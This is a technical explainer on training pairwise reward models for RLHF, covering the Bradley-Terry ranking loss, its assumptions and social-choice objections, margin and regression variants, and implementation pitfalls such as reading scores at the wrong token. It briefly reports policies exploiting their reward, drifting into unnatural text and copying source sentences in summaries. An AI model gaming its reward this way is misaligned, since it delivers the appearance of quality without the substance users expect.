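# Training pairwise reward models for RLHF and the effect of filtering preference data

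## What a reward model is and how RLHF uses it

A reward model is a language model that takes a prompt and a response and outputs one number, which is higher for responses that people are more likely to prefer. Chatbot developers train reward models because nobody can write a formula for a good answer, although most people can recognise one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare responses, the reward model learns to predict their choices, and another language model then learns to write responses that get high scores.

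The reward model's score replaces human judgement on far more responses than people could read, so its mistakes carry over to the model trained with it. Developers usually check a reward model by measuring its accuracy on comparisons it hasn't seen. They also filter the comparisons before training, for instance by removing very long conversations. How well accuracy measures the reward model's quality, and whether filtering helps, depend on how the training works.

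### The three stages

Language models handle text as tokens, each a word or a piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary. A pretrained language model is a neural network that has learned from a very large body of text to give a probability to every possible next token. It generates text by drawing one token after another from those probabilities. The result is a plausible continuation of a document, but not necessarily an answer to a user's question, and RLHF is meant to address this problem. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the standard recipe, which was used to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT.

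RLHF begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). People write example responses to prompts, and further training makes the model more likely to produce those responses. For InstructGPT, this step involved about 13,000 training prompts and about 40 contractors.

The second stage produces the reward model. The developers sample several responses to the same prompt, mostly from the SFT model, and ask people which they prefer. They take a copy of the SFT model, replace its word-predicting layer with one that outputs a single score, and train it so that preferred responses tend to score higher. InstructGPT's labellers ranked four to nine responses to each of roughly 33,000 prompts, which yielded 6 to 36 pairs per prompt.

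In the last stage another copy of the SFT model, now called the policy, receives prompts and writes responses. The reward model scores each finished response, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. The usual algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), keeps each adjustment small. This stage used 31,000 prompts for InstructGPT and no human labels at all. The policy's objective is

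$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\, r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}(y \mid x)} \,\right]$$

where $x$ is a prompt from the collection $D$, $y$ is the response that the policy $\pi$ writes, $r(x,y)$ is its score and $\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}$ is the model as it stood after the first stage. The second term is a penalty for moving away from the SFT model, and $\beta$ sets its weight. Its average is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of the policy from the SFT model: the mean, over text sampled from the policy, of the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities for that text.

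As an invented example, suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and the reward model gives a response a score of 1.5. If the policy is ten times as likely as the SFT model to write that response, the penalty is 0.1 × 2.3, which leaves a reward of 1.27. If the policy is a million times as likely to write it, the penalty is 1.38, which leaves only 0.12. Small changes per token can produce a ratio that large because token probabilities multiply. A hundred-token response reaches it when each token is about 15 per cent more probable than under the SFT model.

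*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) gives two reasons for the penalty. It discourages the policy from collapsing to a single stock response, and it keeps the policy's text similar to the text the reward model was trained on. The second reason matters more for what follows, because a reward model's scores are less trustworthy on text unlike its training data. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) used an automatic sentiment classifier as the reward and found that the further the policy was allowed to drift, the higher its reward and the less natural its writing.

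Developers can also go round the loop again, collecting new comparisons on the latest policy's responses and retraining the reward model on them.

### What a preference pair records

A preference pair consists of a prompt, two responses and a label showing which response somebody preferred. The preferred response is called "chosen" and the other "rejected". *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022) includes a pair from a hand-written test set in which the prompt asks for help understanding how a US presidential election works. The chosen response is "I'm sorry but I don't know the answer. Perhaps you can Google it?" The rejected response is a fluent account of the Electoral College that gives the total number of electors as 270 and the number needed to win as 250. (The real figures are 538 and 270.) The label favors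 honesty over a confident error, but Anthropic's reward models scored the rejected response much higher. Bai and colleagues suspect the models got this example wrong because a person wrote it, while the models had been trained only on responses written by language models.

Labellers are usually asked to compare responses because grading them from one to ten would require every labeller to keep to the same scale over time and across different kinds of prompt. In early experiments, Ziegler and colleagues asked for absolute numbers and found that people struggled to make fine distinctions consistently. In their tests on synthetic tasks, comparisons were almost as useful as numbers. However, a bare comparison doesn't record how much better the chosen response was. Anthropic's interface did collect the strength of each preference, but Bai and colleagues used it only to discard the weakest preferences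 and weighted the rest equally.

### Training, validation and test sets

A network with billions of adjustable parameters can memorise its training pairs, so its accuracy on them is weak evidence of how well it will judge new ones. Developers therefore adjust the parameters on a training set and use a separate validation set to choose between settings and decide when to stop training. Picking the best of many attempts by validation score makes the winner look slightly better than it is, so developers keep a test set for the final measurement. *Pref-CTRL* (2026) lists 349,000 training, 18,400 validation and 18,400 test pairs for SHP, a dataset of Reddit comments. It lists only two parts for Anthropic's comparison data, 161,000 training pairs and 8,550 test pairs, so users of that data have to set aside validation pairs themselves.

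How the data is split also matters. Ouyang and colleagues split their prompts by customer, so that no customer with prompts in the training set also had prompts in the validation or test set. Splitting individual pairs at random would have made for a much more lenient test, because with up to 36 pairs per prompt, nearly every validation pair would have shared its prompt with pairs in the training set.

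### Where the method came from

RLHF in its present form grew out of work on video games and simulated robots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of clips one or two seconds long, asked which showed better behaviour, and fitted a reward function to the answers. About an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to language models in 2019, using a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. It worked well for adjusting the style of short passages, where 5,000 comparisons were enough. With 60,000 comparisons on summarisation, the policy mostly learned to copy whole sentences from the source, possibly because some labellers treated copying as a quick sign of accuracy. Stiennon and colleagues addressed this in 2020 by using larger models and supervising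 the labellers much more closely. People preferred the summaries from their 1.3-billion-parameter policy to human-written reference summaries 61 per cent of the time, compared with 43 per cent for a model ten times the size trained only with SFT. Ouyang and colleagues then applied RLHF to the full range of requests customers typed, rather than to a single task. Their labellers preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters.

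### Datasets that recur

Much of the public evidence about reward models rests on a handful of datasets.

- The TL;DR comparisons pair two summaries of the same Reddit post. Stiennon and colleagues counted 64,832 of them at release, while the training split that Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, used has 92,858.
- Anthropic HH-RLHF holds conversations in which crowdworkers saw two replies at each turn and picked the more helpful one or, when trying to provoke bad behaviour, the more harmful one. Bai and colleagues report about 118,000 comparisons of the helpful kind and 44,000 of the harmful kind.
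- SHP, from Stanford, takes pairs of comments on one Reddit post and infers the label from votes: a comment counts as chosen if it outscored the other despite appearing later.
- UltraFeedback, by Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *UltraFeedback*, has 63,967 instructions with four responses each, from a pool of 17 models. GPT-4 supplied the grades, from which pairs follow.
- Skywork-Reward-Preference is a set of about 80,000 pairs that its makers filtered from 378,000, as described in *Skywork-Reward* (2024).
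- Arena votes come from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. Two public releases hold about 55,000 and 100,000 of them.

These datasets are not interchangeable. Cui and colleagues give the average response length as 37 tokens in the TL;DR comparisons, 95 in Anthropic's helpfulness data and 305 in UltraFeedback, so a maximum length that removes almost nothing from one dataset could remove much of another. The source of the labels also matters. According to *Human or Synthetic?* (2026), language models fine-tuned on SHP scored below their untrained baseline in every model family, and likely causes include the inferred labels and the forum style of the comments. Votes from real users don't guarantee a good reward model either. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that reward models trained on the two Arena sets averaged 62.5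 and 61.7 over seven benchmark scores, compared with 68.8 for one trained on a version of UltraFeedback.

### Reward models beside checkers and judges

Other methods now supply some of the rewards that once came from reward models. A script can supply the reward when a maths problem has a known answer or a program comes with tests. Developers also train models to predict correctness. Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF (online in 2025, in print in 2026), distinguishes outcome reward models, which estimate at each token whether a solution will turn out right, from process reward models, which score each step of the reasoning. Both learn from right-or-wrong labels on single solutions and need no preference pairs. Lambert nonetheless describes outcome models as relatively niche and writes that most preference tuning still relies on pairwise models. His evidence comes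 mainly from published research and open-source tools, so it is weaker on what the largest companies do internally.

Pairwise reward models remain in use because no script can judge the quality of many kinds of response, such as short stories. Open-ended generation and brainstorming made up 57 per cent of the customer prompts used for InstructGPT's reward model. For such requests, developers can skip the separate reward model by using direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy directly on the preference pairs. Huang and colleagues attribute DPO's appeal to its lower computing requirements, since PPO typically has to keep three or four models in memory and generate new text throughout training. DPO still depends on data quality because it learns from the same kind of pairs.

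The other substitute is a language model that acts as a judge. A judge keeps its word-predicting layer. It receives written instructions, the prompt and usually two responses, and it writes a verdict, often after a short explanation. A scoring reward model reads one response and returns one number. That suits reinforcement learning, where the policy produces responses one at a time and in large numbers (Ziegler and colleagues used two million in a run). A judge costs more per verdict, but its standard can be changed by rewording the instructions, whereas a reward model's standard comes from its training pairs, so changing it means training again. Some developers also train judges specifically for the task and call them generative reward models. Lambert reports that these tend to do worse than scoring models on reward-model benchmarks, although the examples he cites date from 2024 and 2025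 and judges may have improved since.

Often a judge labels the pairs and a scoring model learns from them. In UltraFeedback, the clearest case, Cui and colleagues had GPT-4 grade four responses to each instruction from 1 to 5 on each of four qualities. To keep the grades consistent, GPT-4 saw all four responses together and had a written standard for every grade. A reward model trained on those grades alone agreed with human choices 66.8 per cent of the time, averaged over four human-labelled datasets. Adding other public datasets to the training data raised the figure to 71.0, but the additions included SHP, the TL;DR comparisons and Anthropic's helpfulness data, which were three of the four test datasets. On the fourth, a set of answers to questions from OpenAI's WebGPT project that neither version had trained on, the score only went from 65.1 to 65.2, so almost all of the gain came from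 the other three.

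## The Bradley-Terry model and the ranking loss

A preference pair records which of two responses somebody preferred, but a reward model has to give each response a number of its own. The usual bridge is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. Each item $i$ has a positive strength $p_i$, and its chance of beating item $j$ is its share of their combined strength:

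$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j}$$

A chess player of strength 3 would beat a player of strength 1 three times in four. A neural network can output negative numbers as well as positive ones, so it is convenient to write each strength as $p_i = e^{r_i}$, where the score $r_i$ can be any number. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{r_i}$ then gives

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}} = \sigma(r_i - r_j)$$

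where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Elo ratings in chess rest on the same formula in different units. For a reward model, the items are responses to a prompt and $r$ is the score.

### From the model to the loss

Training starts from the preferences and works back to the scores. The method is maximum likelihood, which means choosing the parameters that make the observed labels as probable as possible. If the labels are independent, the probability of the whole dataset is the product of the probabilities of the individual labels. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and a minus sign turns the search for a maximum into a search for a minimum. The average over $n$ pairs is the Bradley-Terry loss, which many papers call the ranking loss:

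$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \log \sigma(\Delta_k), \qquad \Delta_k = r_\theta(x_k, y_k^{\text{chosen}}) - r_\theta(x_k, y_k^{\text{rejected}})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the reward model's parameters and $\Delta_k$ is the score gap for pair $k$. Some papers write each pair's term in the equivalent form $\log(1 + e^{-\Delta_k})$. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, warns that maximising the average probability, without the logarithm, is a different objective. Suppose one reward model assigns probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to the correct labels of two pairs, and another assigns 0.5 to both. The average probability is 0.5 in both cases, but the loss is 1.20 for the first model and 0.69 for the second, because the logarithm heavily penalises confident mistakes.

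If the chosen response in a pair scores 1.2 and the rejected one scores 0.4, the score gap is 0.8. The predicted probability that people prefer the chosen response is $\sigma(0.8) = 0.69$, and the loss is $-\log 0.69 = 0.371$. An untrained model that scored both responses equally would predict 0.5 and have a loss of 0.693.

Adding 5 to both scores makes them 6.2 and 5.4, but the gap is still 0.8, so the prediction and the loss stay the same. The reward model could add any amount to the scores of all the responses to one prompt, and a different amount for the next prompt, without changing the loss. A score of 3 for a poem and 2 for an answer about tax therefore doesn't mean that the poem is better, and zero doesn't mark the border between good and bad. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) report in *HelpSteer2-Preference* that the scores from their best Bradley-Terry model ran from −33.5 to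 2.65 on one benchmark.

Adding an amount that depends only on the prompt does not change the ideal policy in RLHF, because it shifts the reward of every response to that prompt equally. But doubling both scores in the example would double the gap to 1.6 and raise the predicted preference from 0.69 to 0.83, so the labels do constrain the size of the gaps.

### Which pairs move the model

Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes the parameters step by step in the direction that lowers the loss. For one pair, the gradient is

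$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\bigl(1 - \sigma(\Delta)\bigr)\,\bigl(\nabla_\theta\, r_\theta(x, y^{\text{chosen}}) - \nabla_\theta\, r_\theta(x, y^{\text{rejected}})\bigr)$$

The second bracket is the direction that raises the chosen response's score relative to the rejected one's. The first bracket scales the pair's contribution in that direction, and it equals the probability that the reward model gave to the rejected response being preferred.

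| Score gap | Predicted preference for the chosen response | Loss | Strength of the pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.018 | 4.018 | 0.982 |
| −0.8 | 0.310 | 1.171 | 0.690 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| 0.8 | 0.690 | 0.371 | 0.310 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.018 |

A pair gets about 55 times as much weight in the gradient when the model scores the rejected response 4 points above the chosen one as when it scores the chosen response 4 points higher. This is efficient if the labels are correct, since training concentrates on what the model has yet to learn. But a mislabeled pair gets the most weight when the model has learned the right preference from the rest of the data. The weight can't exceed 1, which limits the influence of one bad label, but it never reaches zero.

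The gradient from a correctly ordered pair never reaches zero, so the model can always lower its loss a little by widening the reward gap $\Delta$, even when it is already large. This stops only when labels for the same pair conflict. If ten people judge a pair and seven prefer response A, the loss on that pair is lowest where $\sigma(\Delta) = 0.7$, which is a gap of about 0.85.

### The assumptions, tried on cases

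A gap of 0.85 only measures quality if people's choices arise in the way the formula supposes. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, set out one group of conditions that would produce it. Every response to a prompt has a fixed true utility. Each annotator adds a personal bias to the utility of each response and picks the one with the higher total. The difference between the two biases follows a standard logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve with slightly heavier tails than the normal curve, and its spread is the same for every prompt and pair. The model therefore assumes that

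- quality lies on a single scale,
- preferences are transitive, so that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C,
- annotators share the scale and differ only by random bias,
- the noise is logistic and equally large everywhere.

Even one careful annotator can violate the first of these. Suppose three answers to a medical question have accuracy grades of 7, 6 and 5 and friendliness grades of 3, 4 and 5. The annotator picks the more accurate answer when the accuracy grades differ by two, but considers a difference of one too small to matter and picks the friendlier answer instead. She then prefers the second answer to the first, the third to the second, and the first to the third, so no set of three scores can reproduce her choices.

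A group's preferences can form a cycle even when each member's preferences are consistent. Suppose a third of annotators rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. The three score gaps around the cycle must add up to zero, so the best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three responses the same score and predicts an even split for every pair. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* proposes representing each response by a vector instead of a single number, which can express such cycles while still processing each response only once.

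Opposite tastes among annotators can cancel out in the fitted rewards. If half the annotators always choose the short answer and half always choose the long one, each answer wins half the time and the fitted gap is zero. Annotators who didn't care about length would produce the same data. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, report a proof that the two cases can't be told apart with one comparison from each annotator, but can be with two, under mild conditions. Similarly, if 70% of annotators always choose one answer and 30% always choose the other, the fitted gap is 0.85, the same as for a modest difference in quality that everyone perceives.

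The exact shape of the noise matters least. Louis Thurstone's 1927 model uses the normal curve instead of the logistic one, and once the units match, the two models give similar predictions except where one response nearly always wins. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) treats a response's reward as a probability distribution instead of a fixed number, and derives the Bradley-Terry model as a special case. The assumption that every comparison is equally noisy causes more trouble. Suppose two long proofs answer the same question, one of them contains a fatal error, and most annotators can't follow either. If 55 per cent pick the correct proof, the fitted reward gap is only 0.2, so the model treats the proofs as nearly equal in quality because they were hard to judge.

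### The social-choice objection

When annotators truly disagree, fitting one score to each response amounts to holding a vote. Halpern and colleagues, who survey alignment from the standpoint of social choice theory (the mathematics of combining individual preferences), identify the voting rule as the Borda count. With unlimited comparisons and a score that can be set independently for each response, minimising the Bradley-Terry loss ranks responses by their average chance of beating another response drawn at random from the pool that supplied the comparisons. The proof sets the gradient to zero, which shows that each response's average predicted win rate must equal its actual one at the minimum. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so ranking responses by score also ranks them by actual win rate.

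This choice can change which response ranks first, as an invented example shows. Three of five annotators rank the responses A, C, B, and the other two rank them C, B, A. A 60 per cent majority prefers A to each of the other responses. But C beats B every time and A 40 per cent of the time, so its average win rate is 70 per cent, compared with 60 per cent for A. The fitted scores therefore put C about 0.3 above A and predict that 58 per cent of people would prefer C to A, when only 40 per cent do. Without B, which every annotator ranks below C, A would have come first.

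The result can therefore depend on which responses the developers sampled. Language models often produce several paraphrases of the same answer, and Halpern and colleagues explain that adding near-copies of a response can change the scores of the others. One proposed remedy gives less weight to responses in crowded regions, but someone must define when two responses are close. Developers also often replace several annotators' labels with the majority's choice before training, which changes the rule. In the example, this makes A the winner because A wins both of its majority contests.

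A reward model also can't score each response independently, since the same parameters produce all the scores. Halpern and colleagues describe a theorem by Ge and co-authors about a linear scoring layer on top of fixed features. For some sets of responses and annotators, the fitted model ranks one response below another even though every annotator prefers the first. This can happen because training minimizes the loss over all pairs together, and ranking the unanimous pair correctly would worsen the fit to many others. The theorem shows that such cases exist but not how common they are. Developers usually train the features too, rather than keeping them fixed, but later work extended the result to richer kinds of model.

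One alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, does not score responses on a single scale. It uses predicted preferences between pairs of responses to train a policy to do as well as possible against whichever rival policy would beat it most often. In the circular example above, the ideal policy would give each of the three responses a third of the time. For many requests this method would help little, because annotators broadly agree on which answer is better. The objection to a single scale is strongest where people want different things, as with political questions, humour or how readily an assistant should refuse.

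### One comparison per response

Even if annotators fit the assumptions perfectly, the classical method needs far more comparisons than reward-model data contains. Statisticians designed it for competitors who meet repeatedly. Chatbot Arena fits this design, with Sun and colleagues citing 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, or over 26,000 matches per model on average. Estimating $N$ scores from random pairings takes at least on the order of $N \log N$ comparisons. In typical preference data, each response appears in one pair, so $N$ responses give only $N/2$ comparisons. For 100,000 responses, that is 50,000 comparisons, while $N \log N$ is about 1.15 million.

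If every response had its own adjustable score, the method would fail. Each chosen response would have won its only comparison, so the loss would keep falling as the gap between its score and the rejected response's grew towards infinity, and nothing would connect one pair's scores with another's. More generally, the Bradley-Terry model doesn't always have a unique maximum likelihood estimate, which *Energy-Based Preference Model Offers Better Offline Alignment than the Bradley-Terry Preference Model* describes as well known.

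Reward models avoid the breakdown by computing scores from features of the text, so what a model learns about clear explanations from one pair also applies to responses it has never seen. A sports analyst might similarly predict a new team's results from its players and budget. Sun and colleagues trace the idea to Springall, who in 1973 made each score a weighted sum of known features. Training then reduces to logistic regression (a standard way to predict a yes-or-no outcome) on the difference between the two items' features.

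Sun and colleagues prove a version of this for neural networks that take fixed numerical representations of text as input. If the true reward varies smoothly with those representations and training gets close enough to the lowest possible loss, the predicted preferences approach the true ones as the data grows. The guarantee is weaker for reward gaps when one response nearly always wins. Gaps of 4 and 6 correspond to preferences of 98.2 and 99.8 per cent, so a small error in the probability becomes a large error in the gap. The proof also does not cover the usual practice of training the representations along with the scoring layer.

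Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) also reply that exact scores may be unnecessary. In *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, the published version of their work, they instead require "order consistency", which means that whenever the true reward of one response exceeds that of another, the learned reward should too. Any learned reward that meets this requirement picks the same winner from a batch of candidates as the true reward would, even if the gaps between its scores are distorted.

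Ranking responses correctly is enough when a system generates several responses and keeps the highest-scoring one, which is how Sun and colleagues tested their reward models. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty also depends on the size of the gaps between scores. The optimal policy under that objective multiplies the SFT model's probability for each response by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescales the results to sum to one. With $\beta = 0.1$, a gap of 0.8 raises the chosen response's probability relative to the rejected one's by a factor of about 3,000. Doubling every score preserves the order but raises that factor to nearly 9 million. A developer can correct for uniform scaling by changing $\beta$, but not for a distortion that widens some gaps and narrows others.

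If only the order of the scores matters, the loss also doesn't need to compare responses in pairs. Sun and colleagues trained ordinary classifiers to predict whether a single response had won or lost its comparison, without seeing the other response, and used the classifier's output as the score. Across more than 12,000 runs with six language models and prompts from Anthropic's two datasets, the classifiers generally did better than Bradley-Terry models, except when fewer than about 10 per cent of the labels were wrong. An existing reward model supplied all the labels, and errors were added according to a formula, so this threshold may differ for human mistakes.

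The same experiments tested comparisons between responses to different prompts. The standard loss leaves the differences in score between such responses arbitrary, and these comparisons would make them meaningful. Adding the comparisons improved the results, most of all when the two responses to each prompt were similar in quality. But people may find it much harder to compare, for example, a poem with an answer about tax than a program does, since the program only has to subtract two numbers.

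### Margins, ties and ratings

The standard loss uses only the direction of each preference. When annotators also record its strength, a developer can require a larger gap for stronger preferences. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its chat models of that year, subtracts a margin $m$ inside the logistic function:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{margin}} = -\log \sigma(\Delta - m)$$

For the pair with a gap of 0.8, a margin of 1 raises the loss from 0.371 to 0.798, and a margin of 3 raises it to 2.305. The margin therefore pushes the reward model to widen the gap more than the standard loss would. *Llama 2* found that the margin improved accuracy on pairs where annotators saw a clear difference. The margin also pushed scores towards the two extremes, and larger margins strengthened this effect. According to Lambert, the Llama 3 team dropped the margin because they saw diminishing improvements after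 scaling.

Fixed margins depend on annotators using words such as "slightly" and "significantly" in the same way. *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (2024) avoided the extra annotation by adjusting each margin according to the reward model's own confidence. Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, ask annotators a different question: which of two preferences is the stronger one? The gap of the weaker pair then becomes the margin for the stronger pair:

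$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adaptive}} = -\log \sigma\bigl(\Delta_{\text{strong}} - \text{sg}[\Delta_{\text{weak}}]\bigr)$$

The symbol sg, for "stop gradient", means that training treats the weaker gap as a fixed number. Without it, the model could lower the loss by reversing the order of the weaker pair.

Chittepu and colleagues tested the idea in DPO, which trains a policy directly on pairs, and derived the comparisons of strength from the grades in UltraFeedback. When every pair served equally often as the stronger one, accuracy on test pairs was about 8 percentage points higher than with the next-best alternative. This is surprising because one alternative used the true differences in grade as margins. Accuracy rose on weak preferences but fell somewhat on strong ones, and the policy's writing was worse. Choosing the pairs at random, which made strong preferences appear more often, gave lower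 accuracy but better writing. Since these were DPO policies, the results may not hold for separate reward models.

Ties need a rule of their own, because the Bradley-Terry formula always names a winner. One convention, which Halpern and colleagues mention, counts a tie as half a win for each side. The loss for a tied pair is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{tie}} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(\Delta) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(-\Delta)$$

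which is lowest when the two scores are equal. Dropping ties is simpler, but it discards the pairs that would have held some scores together, and every remaining pair pushes scores apart.

Where annotators rank more than two responses, the Plackett-Luce model extends the formula. It treats a ranking as a series of choices: the best response from the whole set, then the best of those left, and so on. For three responses in the order $a$, $b$, $c$, the probability is

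$$P(a \succ b \succ c) = \frac{e^{r_a}}{e^{r_a} + e^{r_b} + e^{r_c}} \times \frac{e^{r_b}}{e^{r_b} + e^{r_c}}$$

With two responses it reduces to Bradley-Terry. Lambert gives the early Starling chat models as an example of its use.

Regression does without comparisons. Annotators grade each response separately, and training minimises the squared difference between the model's score and the grade $g$:

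$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{regression}} = \bigl(r_\theta(x,y) - g\bigr)^2$$

The score now has a fixed meaning, for instance 4 for a perfectly helpful response and 0 for an unhelpful one.

### Ratings and preferences head to head

Researchers had little basis for choosing between regression and Bradley-Terry training until Wang and colleagues collected both kinds of label for the same responses. Their earlier dataset, HelpSteer2, already had grades for qualities such as helpfulness and correctness. For HelpSteer2-Preference, three to five annotators usually compared each pair of responses and said whether one was slightly better, better or much better. The form had no option for a tie, to discourage annotators from avoiding a choice. Wang and colleagues then averaged the three most similar judgements, dropped the 10 per cent of tasks with the widest disagreement, and excluded the 22 per cent of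 samples whose average rounded to zero. That left 7,118 pairs, including 6,766 for training.

The two kinds of label largely agreed, with a correlation of 0.90 between the strength of the preference and the difference in helpfulness grades. But when two responses had the same grade, annotators still showed a consistent preference in 45.5 per cent of cases. Wang and colleagues also derived preferences from the grades in early experiments, and these were comparatively poor training data for Bradley-Terry models.

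All the reward models started from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Besides the standard and margin losses, Wang and colleagues introduced a scaled loss, $-m\log\sigma(\Delta)$, which multiplies the whole term by the preference strength $m$ (1, 2 or 3). A preference of strength $m$ then counts as if it appeared $m$ times in the data, but the model doesn't have to reach a minimum gap. They tested the models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse response. The scores are the average accuracy over its four categories, in per cent.

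| Training loss | Starting from the language model | Starting from the helpfulness regression model |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on five qualities | 92.4 | – |
| Regression on helpfulness only | 93.0 | – |
| Bradley-Terry, standard | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Bradley-Terry with margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Bradley-Terry, scaled | 92.7 | 93.7 |

The best regression model and the best Bradley-Terry model built directly on the language model differ by 0.3 points, which means little because sampling error alone is roughly half a point for a test of this size. Wang and colleagues conclude that the type of label matters less than using all the information in it. The scaled loss beat the standard one by 1.2 points, which supports their conclusion. Training on grades first and preferences second gave the best result in the table, 93.7. Extrapolating further along the change in parameters between those two stages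 raised the score to 94.1.

The standard loss can still be competitive. In the same experiment, it scored 97.9 on reasoning, compared with 96.0 for the scaled loss, and scored lower mainly on safety and on pairs where both responses were good. *Skywork-Reward* compared several loss functions on its own data and found that the standard Bradley-Terry loss gave the best balance across the same four categories.

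The choice between a regression model and a Bradley-Terry model may depend more often on the intended use than on a one-point difference in accuracy. A developer who wants to discard all SFT examples below a certain quality can set a threshold on a regression model's scores. This doesn't work with a Bradley-Terry model, because its scores are meaningful only relative to the scores of other responses to the same prompt. Those relative scores are enough for RLHF, where the optimal policy depends only on how much higher or lower each response scores than the others.

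## Turning a fine-tuned language model into a reward model

A reward model has to process a whole conversation before it can score the response. A language model that has gone through SFT can already do this, so developers change only its last layer. This takes a few lines of code, but several small mistakes produce a model that runs normally and gives wrong scores.

### Replacing the output layer

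A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, its hidden vector, and revises that vector over many layers. The output layer multiplies the final vector by a table of weights with one column per vocabulary token, which gives every possible next token a score. In the 6.7-billion-parameter model that Stiennon and colleagues used, hidden vectors have 4,096 entries and the vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so a table of that shape holds about 206 million weights. The reward head that replaces it has 4,096 weights, $w$, and a single bias, $b$:

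$$r(x,y) = w \cdot h_T + b$$

Here $h_T$ is the hidden vector at the last token of the response. Each hidden vector depends only on its own token and earlier tokens, so only the last one can reflect the whole response.

```
backbone = copy of the SFT model without its output layer
w = d random numbers with standard deviation 1/sqrt(d + 1)
b = 0

score(prompt, response):
    tokens = tokenize(prompt and response in the chat template)
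             + end-of-text token
    h = backbone(tokens)              # one vector of length d per token
    return w · h[end-of-text position] + b

for each batch of preference pairs:
    gap  = score(prompt, chosen) - score(prompt, rejected)
    loss = average of -log(sigmoid(gap)) over the batch
    adjust backbone and w to lower the loss

b = -(average score of the human-written example responses)
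```

The model scores the two responses in a pair separately, using the same weights and placing the prompt before each one. Neither response affects the other's score, so the finished model can score a single response. The bias cancels out of the difference between the two scores, so training leaves it at zero and the last line can set it to any value.

A standard Bradley-Terry reward model needs a head with exactly one output, but some reward heads have several. The head in *HelpSteer2* (2024) has five, one for each quality that the annotators graded. According to the Interconnects newsletter post *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench*, many public reward models have more than one output by mistake, because developers build them with a Hugging Face class normally used for classification.

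### Reading the score at the right token

The loss uses only the score at the end-of-text token. The head can produce a number at any other position, but that number has no defined meaning. Huang and colleagues print these numbers for a summary ending in "leave me alone?". The head gives −4.87 at the first token, −1.83 at "alone", 0.24 at the question mark and 0.65 at the end-of-text token. A program that reads the score one or two positions too early gets a plausible but wrong value without an error message.

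Padding is a common cause of this mistake. Graphics processors handle a batch of texts as a rectangular table, so programs fill out the shorter texts with padding tokens. Huang and colleagues pad every text to 638 tokens, and their code takes the token just before the first padding token. This works only if the padding token differs from the end-of-text token. Many programs use one token for both, so the first match is the end-of-text token itself, and the code takes the last word or punctuation mark instead. Sharing the token also causes a problem in SFT, because training that ignores padding then ignores the end-of-text token too, and the model never learns to stop writing.

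A response without an end-of-text token has no valid score. In reinforcement learning, the token is missing when the policy reaches its maximum length mid-sentence. Huang and colleagues replace the reward model's output for such responses with a fixed score of −1. Cutting off the end of a long input can also remove the token. Interconnects found this problem in a public reward model even though the setting that adds the token was on.

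Chat models also expect a template, a set of markers that show where each turn begins and ends, and a reward model needs the same template in use as in training. Interconnects tested one public model with the right template and with a wrong one. The average score for chosen responses was 3.61 with the right template and 2.68 with the wrong one, but accuracy hardly changed (45.2 and 46.6 per cent), so a check of accuracy alone would have missed the error. (The model measures how harmful a response is, so there was little reason for it to agree with general preferences.)

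Some variation in scores remains even when the tokens are correct. A DeBERTa-type model gave five identical copies of a text in one batch scores between −1.98 and −2.74 because the software handled batches wrongly. A correctly built model of another type had accuracies of 76.4, 77.1 and 77.6 per cent on the same 985 prompts at batch sizes of 1, 5 and 20. Small numerical differences can reverse the order of two responses with nearly equal scores. Interconnects puts the unavoidable error at 1 to 3 per cent for most results, which is as large as many published differences between reward models.

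### Starting the head and fixing the zero point

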